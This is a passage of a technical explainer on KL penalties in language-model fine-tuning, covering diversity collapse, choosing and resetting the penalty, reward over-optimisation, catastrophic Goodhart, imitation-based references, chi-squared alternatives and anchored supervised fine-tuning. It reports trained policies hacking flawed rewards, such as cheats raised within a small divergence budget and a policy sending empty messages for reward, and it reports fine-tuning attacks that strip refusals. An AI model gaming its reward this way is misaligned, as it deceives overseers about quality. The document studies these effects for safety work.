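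The ARMOR method drops the KL penalty and instead includes one correct answer from the reference in each group of responses. The update also uses a weighted mixture of the policy's and the reference's probabilities, which allows larger changes where the reference gives a token substantial probability. Continuing from the DAPO checkpoints, ARMOR raised the average mathematics score from 40.6% to 45.8% for the Qwen2.5 model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The average share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose by less than 2 points. Adding the reference's answers was enough to keep training stable. Using the mixture alone raised the score at first, but the model later got worse.

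### What happens before training reaches the target

Under both the target account and the direction account, a policy can have a small reverse KL and still lose much of the reference's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this to the target, which has so little variety that even a flexible policy trained perfectly would lose much of the reference's. Under the direction account, the variety is lost because of how a policy falls short of the target.

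Tasks with rewards of only 1 and 0 can distinguish the two. The target keeps the relative odds of correct answers the same as in the reference, so it cannot make correct answers less varied. Nor can it reduce the chance of solving a training problem within 16 attempts, because it never lowers the probability of a correct answer. When training does either, something other than the target must be responsible. The target also cannot explain any run that settled on 2 in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference preferred, and the target never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers.

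d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested exactly this case. Their benchmark has five kinds of problem with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and its checker identifies which solution a response contains. They measured the probability that two correct responses to a problem use different solutions, which does not rise merely because the model becomes more accurate. After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had become less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. On Python problems, the number it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

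They blame the training process. A correct solution that the policy writes more often gets more reinforcement, so it becomes more common still. This happens even when the gradient is exact rather than estimated from samples. Without a penalty, the gradient on a token's logit is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the example where B and C are both correct, the initial gradients are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for B and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for C, so B's lead grows. If we follow the gradient in small steps until the policy is 99% accurate, B has 81.9% and C has 17.1%. The target for a very small β would give them 60% and 40%.

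A KL penalty would eventually restore the 60:40 split, but at β = 0.001 and a learning rate of 1, this would take thousands of updates. The penalty has the right optimum here, but training would normally stop long before reaching it.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* emphasises a different cause, a policy that cannot represent its target. In its toy test, the policy generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the response is correct if the first and last tokens match. The policy conditions each token only on the previous one, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.01 it put 99.6% on one of them.

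The policy's limits explain the first result but not the second. The policy can also represent a mixture of the three repeated sequences, which is fully correct too and closer to the reference. This mixture therefore scores higher on the objective than any one of the sequences, but gradient ascent failed to find it. The same paper reports that a policy able to represent the target also collapses at small β when training starts from the reference. The policy that minimises forward KL to the correct answers kept more variety in this test, but only 39% of its answers were correct, compared with 35% for the reference.

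If the main problem is that rare solutions stop appearing in the samples, then storing them should help. d'Aliberti and colleagues keep one example of each correct solution the model has found and train on all of them equally, alongside the usual updates. They compared this replay with a KL penalty on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, using six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. Two of the tasks gave opposite results:

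| Task | Method | Solved within 8 attempts | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal planning | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 82.5% | 93.1% |
| | Replay | 79.7% | 55.7% |
| Algebra | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 20.7% | 9.9% |
| | Replay | 81.6% | 3.9% |

In meal planning, the reference already had a 91% chance of giving two different correct answers, and the penalty preserved that variety. In algebra, the penalty kept a little more variety but prevented most of the learning. Averaged over the three tasks where the model's initial variety was measurable, the model solved more problems with replay than with the penalty at the same level of variety. Replay processes extra examples, so the two methods did not use equal compute.

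DPH-RL, ARMOR and replay all train on correct answers that the current policy did not have to produce again. This is the most likely reason they succeed when rewards are equal. The gradient from a stored answer does not vanish when the policy stops producing that answer, whereas a penalty on fresh samples can do little to restore it. When rewards differ and β is small, GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation also applies, and the developer has to change the rewards or β.

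### Choosing β

For rewards of 1 and 0, a developer can work backwards from the success rate they want. If the reference succeeds with probability A and the target should succeed with probability μ, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives

1/β = log [μ/(1 − μ)] + log [(1 − A)/A]

The same work also gives the smallest KL with which any policy can reach a success rate of μ, and for perfect accuracy this is −log A:

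| Reference's success rate | β for a 90% target | Least KL for 90% | Least KL for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 nats | 2.30 nats |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 90% | no reward needed | 0 | 0.11 nats |

The same β therefore sets very different target success rates for easy and hard problems. Estimating A takes only a batch of samples from the reference. The last two columns apply to whole responses of any length, so they are a useful check during training. If the reference solves a problem half the time and the policy has moved 20 nats from it, almost all of that movement was not needed for accuracy.

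Typical values of β are far smaller than those in the table. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001. At that value, the target for a 1-or-0 reward has practically no errors. In such a run, the number of updates and the learning rate limit how far the policy moves from the reference more than the target does.

When the KL term is in the loss, GRPO's normalisation of rewards has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If β is nominally 0.04, its effective value is about 0.02 for a problem the policy solves half the time and 0.004 for one it solves 1% of the time. The effective value changes as the policy improves.

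Instead of fixing β, a developer can choose a target KL and have the program adjust β to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019 with a controller that updates β after each batch. It subtracts the target from the measured KL, divides by the target, limits the result to ±0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of that result, so β changes by at most 2% at a time. The developer no longer has to guess how β relates to the scale of the rewards, but still has to decide how much divergence is acceptable. Because the controller uses only the average KL, the policy can also drift far from the reference on some prompts while barely moving on others.

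These signs suggest that β is wrong:

| Measurement | β too high | β too low |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | levels off early | keeps rising |
| Accuracy on new problems | hardly changes | rises, then falls |
| KL from the reference | stays near zero | grows far beyond what the accuracy needs |
| Problems solved within many attempts | about as many as the reference | fewer than the reference |

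Li and colleagues found that a reverse-KL coefficient above 0.02 kept the model from learning more than it did with DAPO, so they used 0.01. In the ARMOR experiments, 0.1 was too low to prevent the decline and 1 was too high to allow progress, and Huang and colleagues tried no values in between. The signs in the last column can also come from the training process, so if a larger β stops the progress as well as the problem, adding stored correct answers is a better next step.

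### Resetting the reference

In a long run, the penalty may eventually prevent the policy from improving further. Some developers then replace the reference with the current policy, which resets the divergence to zero. If each stage of training reaches its target, the reference after the first stage is proportional to Q · exp(R/β). The second stage multiplies this by exp(R/β) again, so its target is proportional to Q · exp(2R/β). After n stages, the target is the same as for a single run from the original reference with β/n in place of β.

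In the three-token example, ten stages at β = 1 end at the β = 0.1 target, where C has 99.98%, although each stage looks like a modest change on its own. Resetting the reference therefore has the same effect as gradually lowering β. Logging only the divergence from the latest reference doesn't show the total divergence from the original model, so that model should also be kept for measurement.

Huang and colleagues tested resets within ARMOR. Replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher accuracy than never replacing it. ARMOR improved both the policy's best checkpoint and one from 60 steps later, after the policy's score had dropped, but starting from the best checkpoint gave a better final result. ARMOR uses its reference as a source of correct answers and has no KL penalty, so these results are only indirect evidence about resets in an ordinary penalised run. More directly,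 Huang and colleagues briefly report that performance deteriorated quickly when they continued training with a KL penalty towards the original base model instead of the best checkpoint.

### Dropping the penalty

Several recent algorithms have no KL term. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *PrAg-PO* that DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO all remove it from GRPO because staying close to the reference may limit reasoning. Lu and colleagues also drop the term, which they describe as common practice. Without it, training no longer requires running the reference model on every response.

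These algorithms still limit individual updates by clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set proportion from its value when the policy generated the batch. But clipping does not limit the total change over many batches. And when rewards are only 1 or 0, the objective without a penalty gives the same score to every policy that is always correct, however many different solutions it produces.

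In Lu and colleagues' tests, DAPO averaged higher than GRPO on mathematics benchmarks for all three small models, by 1.5, 1.6 and 5.2 points. This is weak evidence for removing the penalty, because DAPO also changes the clipping limits, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and averages the loss differently. Shah and colleagues' on-policy test isolates the effect better, and training without a penalty worked best there. But their runs with stale samples became unstable without the penalty.

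The evidence for keeping a penalty is also mixed. Li and colleagues found that the reverse KL penalty preserved more solutions than DAPO on Bird and Spider but fewer on mathematics. Dropping the penalty is most reasonable for a short on-policy run with a reliable checker, when first-attempt accuracy is the main goal. The case for keeping it is stronger when samples are stale, the reference already has the variety the developer wants, or the reward is a learned model that the policy could exploit.

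## What a small divergence does not guarantee

Many developers use the KL penalty as a safety measure, to keep a policy close to a reference that behaves acceptably. If the divergence is tiny, the policy should behave acceptably too. At the larger divergences that reinforcement learning usually reaches, behaviour that is rare under the reference can become common even when the policy stays within its divergence limit, and a flawed reward can cause this.

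### What a KL budget proves

Pinsker's inequality states that the probabilities P and Q give to any class of outputs differ by at most √(KL/2). The largest such difference is the total variation distance, which is 0.2 in the running example, where the bound is 0.206. At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the probability of a class can change by at most 10 percentage points. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

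For rare behaviour, a direct calculation is much sharper. Divide all responses into those that show the behaviour and those that do not, and let the first class have probability q under the reference and p under the policy. Merging outputs never increases a KL divergence, so

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(P‖Q)

The largest p that satisfies this is the most the budget allows. A policy can reach it by multiplying the probability of everything in the class by one factor and everything else by another. If the class has a probability of one in a million under the reference, the limits are:

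| Budget per response | Largest probability under the policy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 5 nats | 41% |
| 13.82 nats | 100% |

In a training log that reports KL per token, 5 nats can look harmless.

A simpler bound shows how little the reference's caution helps:

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/q)

The bound depends on q, the reference's probability for the output, only through its logarithm. To halve the bound, the developer would have to square q, for example from one in a million to one in a trillion. Even then, a divergence of 5 nats would allow the trained model to produce the output about 20% of the time.

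These are upper bounds, and a policy reaches them only by using all of the allowed divergence to raise the probability of one class. But the total divergence is not enough to tell how the policy used it. Raising a success rate from 50% to 90% takes at least 0.37 nats, as the previous section showed. The same 0.37 nats could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million class to about 4%.

Averaging the divergence over prompts can hide even larger changes on a few of them. With an average budget of 0.1 nats, a policy could match the reference exactly on 99.3% of prompts and always produce the rare output on the rest. An evaluation that didn't include those prompts would show no difference from the reference.

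Forward KL gives even less protection. A model can raise a rare class to probability p with a KL(Q‖P) of only about −log(1 − p), so 0.53 nats allows a probability of 41%, and 5 nats allows 99.3%. This applies to code that puts k3 in the loss, because the average gradient of k3 is the gradient of forward KL.

### Rising reward, falling quality

When the reward is wrong, optimising it can make a policy worse even if the policy stays close to the reference. A reward model is trained on a limited number of human comparisons and is only a proxy for quality. In over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

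Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human labels at every step. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. Its preferences trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and a policy was then free to optimise against each proxy. With d = √KL(P‖Q), true reward followed one of two curves:

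best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL of the resulting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In both curves, true reward rises to a peak and then falls, returning to its starting level when the KL is 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

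Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the true reward. The penalty acted like early stopping, only limiting how far the policy moved from the reference. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method does not carry over to the other.

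Later work supports both results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B learned from the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge. When a stronger judge assessed the results, the policy showed similar reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training judge) at penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

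How large a budget a reward model can support depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log(average of eᶠ under Q)

Suppose the quality R of the reference's responses has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Setting f = t(R − μ) bounds the policy's gain in quality by KL/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t gives

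gain ≤ σ√(2 KL)

so 5 nats can buy at most 3.2 standard deviations. This explains the square root in the earlier curves.

The second limit comes from the data. In the model used by Aouad and colleagues, M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and carry no information about others. If a share s of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is also at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2sM)). They therefore recommend capping the divergence at a value that grows like log(sM). Ten times as many comparisons would raise this cap by only about 2.3 nats.

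The experiments testing this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best achievable quality closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.992, though log M fitted almost as well at 0.990. √M fitted much worse, at 0.803. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently, so the rule gives only a rough sense of scale for such a run.

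Even a policy that reaches its target exactly inherits the proxy's mistakes. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference and the proxy scores the worse one higher, the target gives that one a higher probability. When the proxy rewards cheats and real solutions equally, the target keeps the reference's ratio of cheats to real solutions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case where keeping this ratio was harmful. Training without a penalty had reduced the share of cheats among accepted answers. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

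### Heavy-tailed rewards

The square-root bound depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rewards under the reference are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high expected reward while their KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

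Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻² for every t above 1, so the average reward is 2. Outcomes above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Raise this to 0.001 and scale the other outcomes down to compensate. The KL is

0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats

Each of these outcomes has a reward above one million, so the change adds at least 1,000 to the expected reward. It adds about 2,000 if their relative probabilities stay the same. Moving one millionth of the probability to outcomes with rewards above one billion gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats.

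If true quality is light-tailed and the extreme rewards come from errors in the proxy, the policy's average quality ends up no better than the reference's as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A larger β does not help, because the normalising constant Z from the previous section is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

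The penalty can work when the tails are light. If the proxy reward is the sum of quality V and an independent error X, the factor exp((V + X)/β) in the target splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the target weights quality exactly as it would with a perfect reward. When quality has no upper limit and the tails of both V and X fall faster than any exponential, lowering β raises expected quality without bound. For example, if V and X are both Gaussian with standard deviation 1, optimising the proxy within a divergence of 5 nats raises it by 4.47 and raises quality by half as much, 2.24.

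This result cannot explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since quality never falls in it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. In their example, quality is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly finds responses in that range with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as 0. It is actually 1, because selection favours the top of the range, but quality still stops improving.

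Two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were tested to see whether their scores were light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. For random tokens, it was less clear whether the larger model's scores were light-tailed. The tests also included a search for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence found 1% of the time would increase reward very inefficiently, gaining less than 0.03 for a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama.

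This result is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are independent of quality. Training might also never find the policies in the theorem, because it cannot reinforce an outcome of probability 10⁻¹² until it samples one. The danger is greater with uncapped rewards such as trading profits, which are known to have heavy tails. Capping the reward removes this failure but not the rare-event problem. If a cheat earns the maximum reward of 1 and has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, a policy with a divergence of 5 nats can still cheat 41% of the time.

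### A reference that only imitates

So far we have assumed that the reference is trustworthy, but in practice it is usually a model trained to predict what people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can be close to such a reference without being close to the people it imitates.

A policy can have a small divergence to an imitator and still have a large one to the person being imitated, because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, while the imitator takes it 1% of the time and otherwise chooses actions in the same proportions as the person. Predictive training minimises the divergence from the person to the imitator, which here is −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats. If a policy copies the imitator exactly, its divergence to the imitator is zero, but its divergence to the person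 is infinite.

The main argument concerns new situations, where an imitator must allow for behaviour it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives a program L bits long a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Any explanation of how the person acts can be modified so that, once some event E occurs, the person switches to pursuing the policy's reward as effectively as possible.

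If E has never happened, the original and modified programs fit the data equally well. The modified program is longer by D bits, which describe the event, the reward and the search for a good strategy. The imitator must therefore give it at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the original. Summed over all programs, the imitator's weight on switching to reward-seeking after E is roughly 2⁻ᴰ or more. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about D log 2 nats.

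If D were 100 bits, it would add 69 nats to the total divergence, however long the policy acts. Over 10,000 actions, that averages 0.007 nats per action. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extraordinarily slowly.

They looked for the same pattern in a real model. The reference was the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher chatting with a student, also played by Mixtral, and it was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A hard limit kept the policy within 10 or 20 nats of the reference over an episode of 256 tokens.

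The policy learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the policy could safely collect reward when both sides sent nothing. Most of the KL came from the first few empty messages, after which the reference itself predicted more of them. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained reference's conversations to those of the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of comparisons, and to those of the 10-nat policy in 84.7%. In longer conversations, a larger share of the 20-nat policy's messages were empty, even though its KL per token was lower. A limit on total KL therefore has to account for what the policy can do after an initial switch.

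This experiment supports part of the argument by showing a policy using a small KL budget to steer an imitator into simple, unwanted behaviour. It does not test whether reward-seeking is simple enough to fit within such a budget, and nobody measured the policy's divergence from real teachers. Cohen and colleagues infer that this divergence exceeded 10 nats because they doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would look like the policy's.

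Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead of the divergence. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If two explanations give an action probabilities of 0.3 and 0.001, the imitator uses 0.001. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the imitator asks for human help with the remaining probability. As long as the set includes the true explanation, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a limit on KL divergence to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit to the person. No one has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

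### The chi-squared penalty

Another remedy penalises large probability ratios more severely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ [P(y) − Q(y)]² / Q(y)

Some papers define χ² with a factor of ½. Without that factor, as here, KL never exceeds χ² and is about half as large near the reference. Far from the reference, χ² is much larger than KL. Raising a one-in-a-million class to 41% gives a χ² of about 168,000, and under a χ² limit of 5, that class can reach a probability of only 0.22%.

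The chi-squared divergence also measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference to the policy. Let σₑ be the standard deviation of the reward error over the reference's outputs. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, give a short proof. The gap between the apparent and true gains is the average, under Q, of (P/Q − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gap is at most

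σₑ √χ²(P‖Q)

The bound holds even when errors depend on quality, but it requires the error to have finite variance. A t⁻³ tail would meet this condition, but the t⁻² example just fails it. Using the bound also requires an estimate of σₑ, and the reference must produce good responses often enough for the policy to favour them without a large χ².

With a penalty of (λ/2)χ², the best policy multiplies each reference probability by max(0, (R − c)/λ), where c is chosen so that the new probabilities sum to one. The multiplier can be zero, and where it is positive it rises linearly with reward rather than exponentially, as it would under a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes a penalty that adds KL to χ², which keeps every probability positive. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses this combined penalty in χPO, a variant of DPO.

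Bakshi and Bose tested chi-squared weighting on simulated robots, not language models. Their planner samples 256 action sequences around a policy that copies demonstrations, then weights them by a reward learned from preferences. Optimising this reward harder cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward model agreed with 75–97% of held-out labels. With human labels, the planner never opened a drawer in 20 runs, while the policy it sampled around opened it in all 10 of its runs.

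Chi-squared weights alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and so did ensembles of reward models. The safest method also set how strongly the planner optimised the reward, using 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals to estimate the reward error. It kept 86–94% of the copied policy's return on two tasks, so it limited the damage but did not improve on the reference. It would also miss any bias that the reward model shares with the person ranking the pairs. Collecting labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most, which suggests that improving the reward helps more than improving the penalty.

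### The case for KL

KL does give a guarantee when reward errors have Gaussian tails. Applying the entropy inequality to the error instead of to quality shows that the proxy can overstate the true gain by at most σₑ√(2 KL), even if errors depend on quality. At 5 nats, that is 3.2 standard deviations. The χ² divergence at 5 nats is at least e⁵ − 1 ≈ 147, so the chi-squared bound is at least 12 standard deviations. If the tails are light, as the tests on reward models suggest, KL gives the stronger guarantee.

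KL is also easier to use on long responses, because it adds up over tokens while χ² compounds. If each of 500 independent tokens has a KL of about 0.01 nats and a χ² of 0.02, the whole response has a KL of about 5 nats and a χ² of about 20,000. A χ² limit on whole responses would allow hardly any change, and an estimate from samples would depend on a few enormous probability ratios. Lambert observes that researchers often add other regularisers to stabilise an experiment and drop them in the next generation of models, but keep the KL penalty.

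Some alternatives to KL are plainly worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, only reward-maximising actions gain probability, and these are the ones to worry about when the reward is flawed. A limit of 0.1 lets a policy take such an action 10% of the time, however rare it was under the reference. KL penalises rarer actions more and rules out any action that the reference never takes. In image generation, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but also somewhat reduced performance.

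These advantages concern average quality, where a few bad responses matter little, and do not extend to outputs that must almost never occur. If the reference model produces a class of outputs once in a million responses, guaranteeing that the trained model produces it less than 1% of the time would require a divergence limit of about 0.08 nats per response. The film-review model of Amini and colleagues averaged 6.76 nats. A developer can learn more by sampling. If 300 independent responses to the relevant prompts contain no instance of the behaviour, its rate on those prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the divergence.

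## Anchoring supervised fine-tuning to a reference model

Developers who use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model something specific, such as how a bank answers its customers, usually want everything else to stay the same, including general knowledge, coding ability and the refusal of harmful requests. Fine-tuning often damages these, and researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much worse at other tasks. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 examples of one simple task at a time, such as writing headlines. They used LoRA, so the trainable parameters amounted to less than 0.5% of the model's size. The average score of the 14-billion-parameter model on six general benchmarks still fell from 68.3 to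 47.4, below the 48.1 that the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored before any fine-tuning.

### The anchored loss

One remedy is to add a KL term to the usual loss:

loss = (average of −log P(y | x) over the new examples) + β · (average KL between P and Q over the anchor prompts)

The reference Q is the model before fine-tuning, and the anchor prompts are the ones on which the developer wants the fine-tuned model to agree with Q. With LoRA, the program can compute Q by switching off the added matrices, so it needs an extra forward pass but no second copy of the model.

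When both terms act on the same prefix, they pull in different directions. Suppose the new examples always continue with one token, to which the reference gives probability q. Under a reverse-KL anchor, the model's best probability p for that token satisfies

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)] = 1/(βp)

A forward-KL anchor turns the loss into a cross-entropy on a mixture of the data and the reference, so the optimal probability for the training token is p = (1 + βq)/(1 + β). For token C from the running example, with q = 0.2, the optimum at β = 1 is 0.58 with the reverse anchor and 0.60 with the forward one. At β = 0.1, the values are 0.9998 and 0.927. As in reinforcement learning, the reverse penalty leaves far less probability on the other tokens when β is small.

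The effect of β also depends on whether the program averages or sums each term over tokens. If it averages the cross-entropy but sums the KL over a 50-token response, β = 0.1 acts like β = 5. For a token with q = 0.001 and a reverse anchor, this lowers the token's optimal probability from 97% to 5%. A value of β that works in one codebase may therefore not work in another.

### Which prompts carry the penalty

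The KL term can be computed on the new examples, on general prompts or on safety prompts. It measures changes only on those prompts, and it affects behaviour on other prompts only because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

A model with two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero, shows why this matters. On the new task, the log-odds of the desired answer are a + b. On unrelated prompts, the log-odds of misbehaving are b − 4, so the model starts out misbehaving 1.8% of the time. Fine-tuning continues until a + b reaches 4, unless the penalty stops it earlier:

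| Prompts in the KL term | a | b | Desired answer on the new task | Misbehaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 98% | 12% |
| New task, with β large enough to halve the change | 1 | 1 | 88% | 5% |
| Unrelated prompts, with large β | 4 | 0 | 98% | 2% |

A penalty on the new task limits a + b, so it reduces the misbehaviour only by reducing the learning. Applying the penalty to the unrelated prompts instead limits only b, so the model can still use a to learn the task. A parameter change adds nothing to this penalty if it leaves the outputs on those prompts the same, even if it changes the outputs on other prompts.

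Real models have no such clean separation, and general prompts can miss what the developer cares about. Asking a thousand questions about cooking and history would barely test whether the model still refuses to help with fraud. Safety prompts would test that, but not whether the model can still write code.

Computing the anchor also requires responses, because a next-token distribution is conditioned on a prefix. The reference model can generate these responses once, before training. Ordinary cross-entropy on the stored responses then estimates the forward-KL anchor from samples, up to a constant, without running the reference during training.

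### Weighting the first tokens

A uniform average gives every token position the same weight, although some matter more for safety. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The model then tends to continue as it began, whether refusing or complying. A small amount of fine-tuning can therefore remove the refusals by changing only those first tokens.

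Their remedy replaces the cross-entropy at token t of the new examples with

−(2/βₜ) · log σ( βₜ · [log P(yₜ) − log Q(yₜ)] )

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and βₜ is larger for the first five tokens than for the rest. Differentiating gives the score function a weight of 2σ(−βₜ · log-ratio). At the start of training the log-ratio is zero and the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. When the log-ratio reaches 1, the weight falls to 0.24 for βₜ = 2 but only to 0.95 for βₜ = 0.1. The model therefore soon stops learning new openings while it continues to learn what follows them.

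In tests, this method protected refusals against several fine-tuning attacks while the models still learned ordinary tasks. It is a poor fit for tasks that mainly teach the model how to start its response, such as always answering with a label. A developer can apply the same idea to a KL anchor by weighting the first tokens of responses to safety prompts more heavily. But if the reference model wrote those responses, nearly all of them are refusals, so the anchor barely constrains what the model does after a harmful opening.

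### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran each method with many hyperparameter settings to compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, yet performance on earlier tasks hardly changed, while supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy reduced it substantially.

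They found that the forward divergence KL(Q‖P), measured on the new task's prompts, predicts the forgetting. Measuring it requires no data from earlier tasks. To test this finding thoroughly, they took a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally accurate.

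Across methods, a quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing pictures. Reverse KL explained 93%, total variation distance 80%, and measures of change in the weights or internal activations between 34% and 58%. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%. The small gap between forward and reverse KL gives little reason to prefer one over the other as a penalty.

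Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the training labels to alter the divergence. Suppose the original network labels an even digit "4" 60% of the time, "2" 19%, "0" 1%, and gives an odd label the remaining 20%. Training it to always answer "0" produces a reverse KL of −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 nats. Removing the odd labels and rescaling the rest gives the closest fully correct distribution, at −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22 nats. Fine-tuning on labels drawn from these closest distributions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. The distribution the model learns therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm, at least in this small network.

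In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relation. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions and solve arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting, but the correlation between forward KL and the drop in performance on other tasks was only 0.52 across two small models, three tasks and three methods.

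Part of the reason is that they pooled tasks with very different scales. Fine-tuning the Llama model on its own correct answers gave a KL of 797 for the puzzles and 39 for the knowledge questions, yet the run on knowledge questions forgot more. Taking the logarithm of the KL raises the correlation to about 0.62. A more serious problem is that, within a task, the KL distinguished reinforcement learning from fine-tuning but didn't help in choosing between two ways of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But of the two fine-tuning runs, one on the model's own answers and one on a larger model's, the run with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six combinations.

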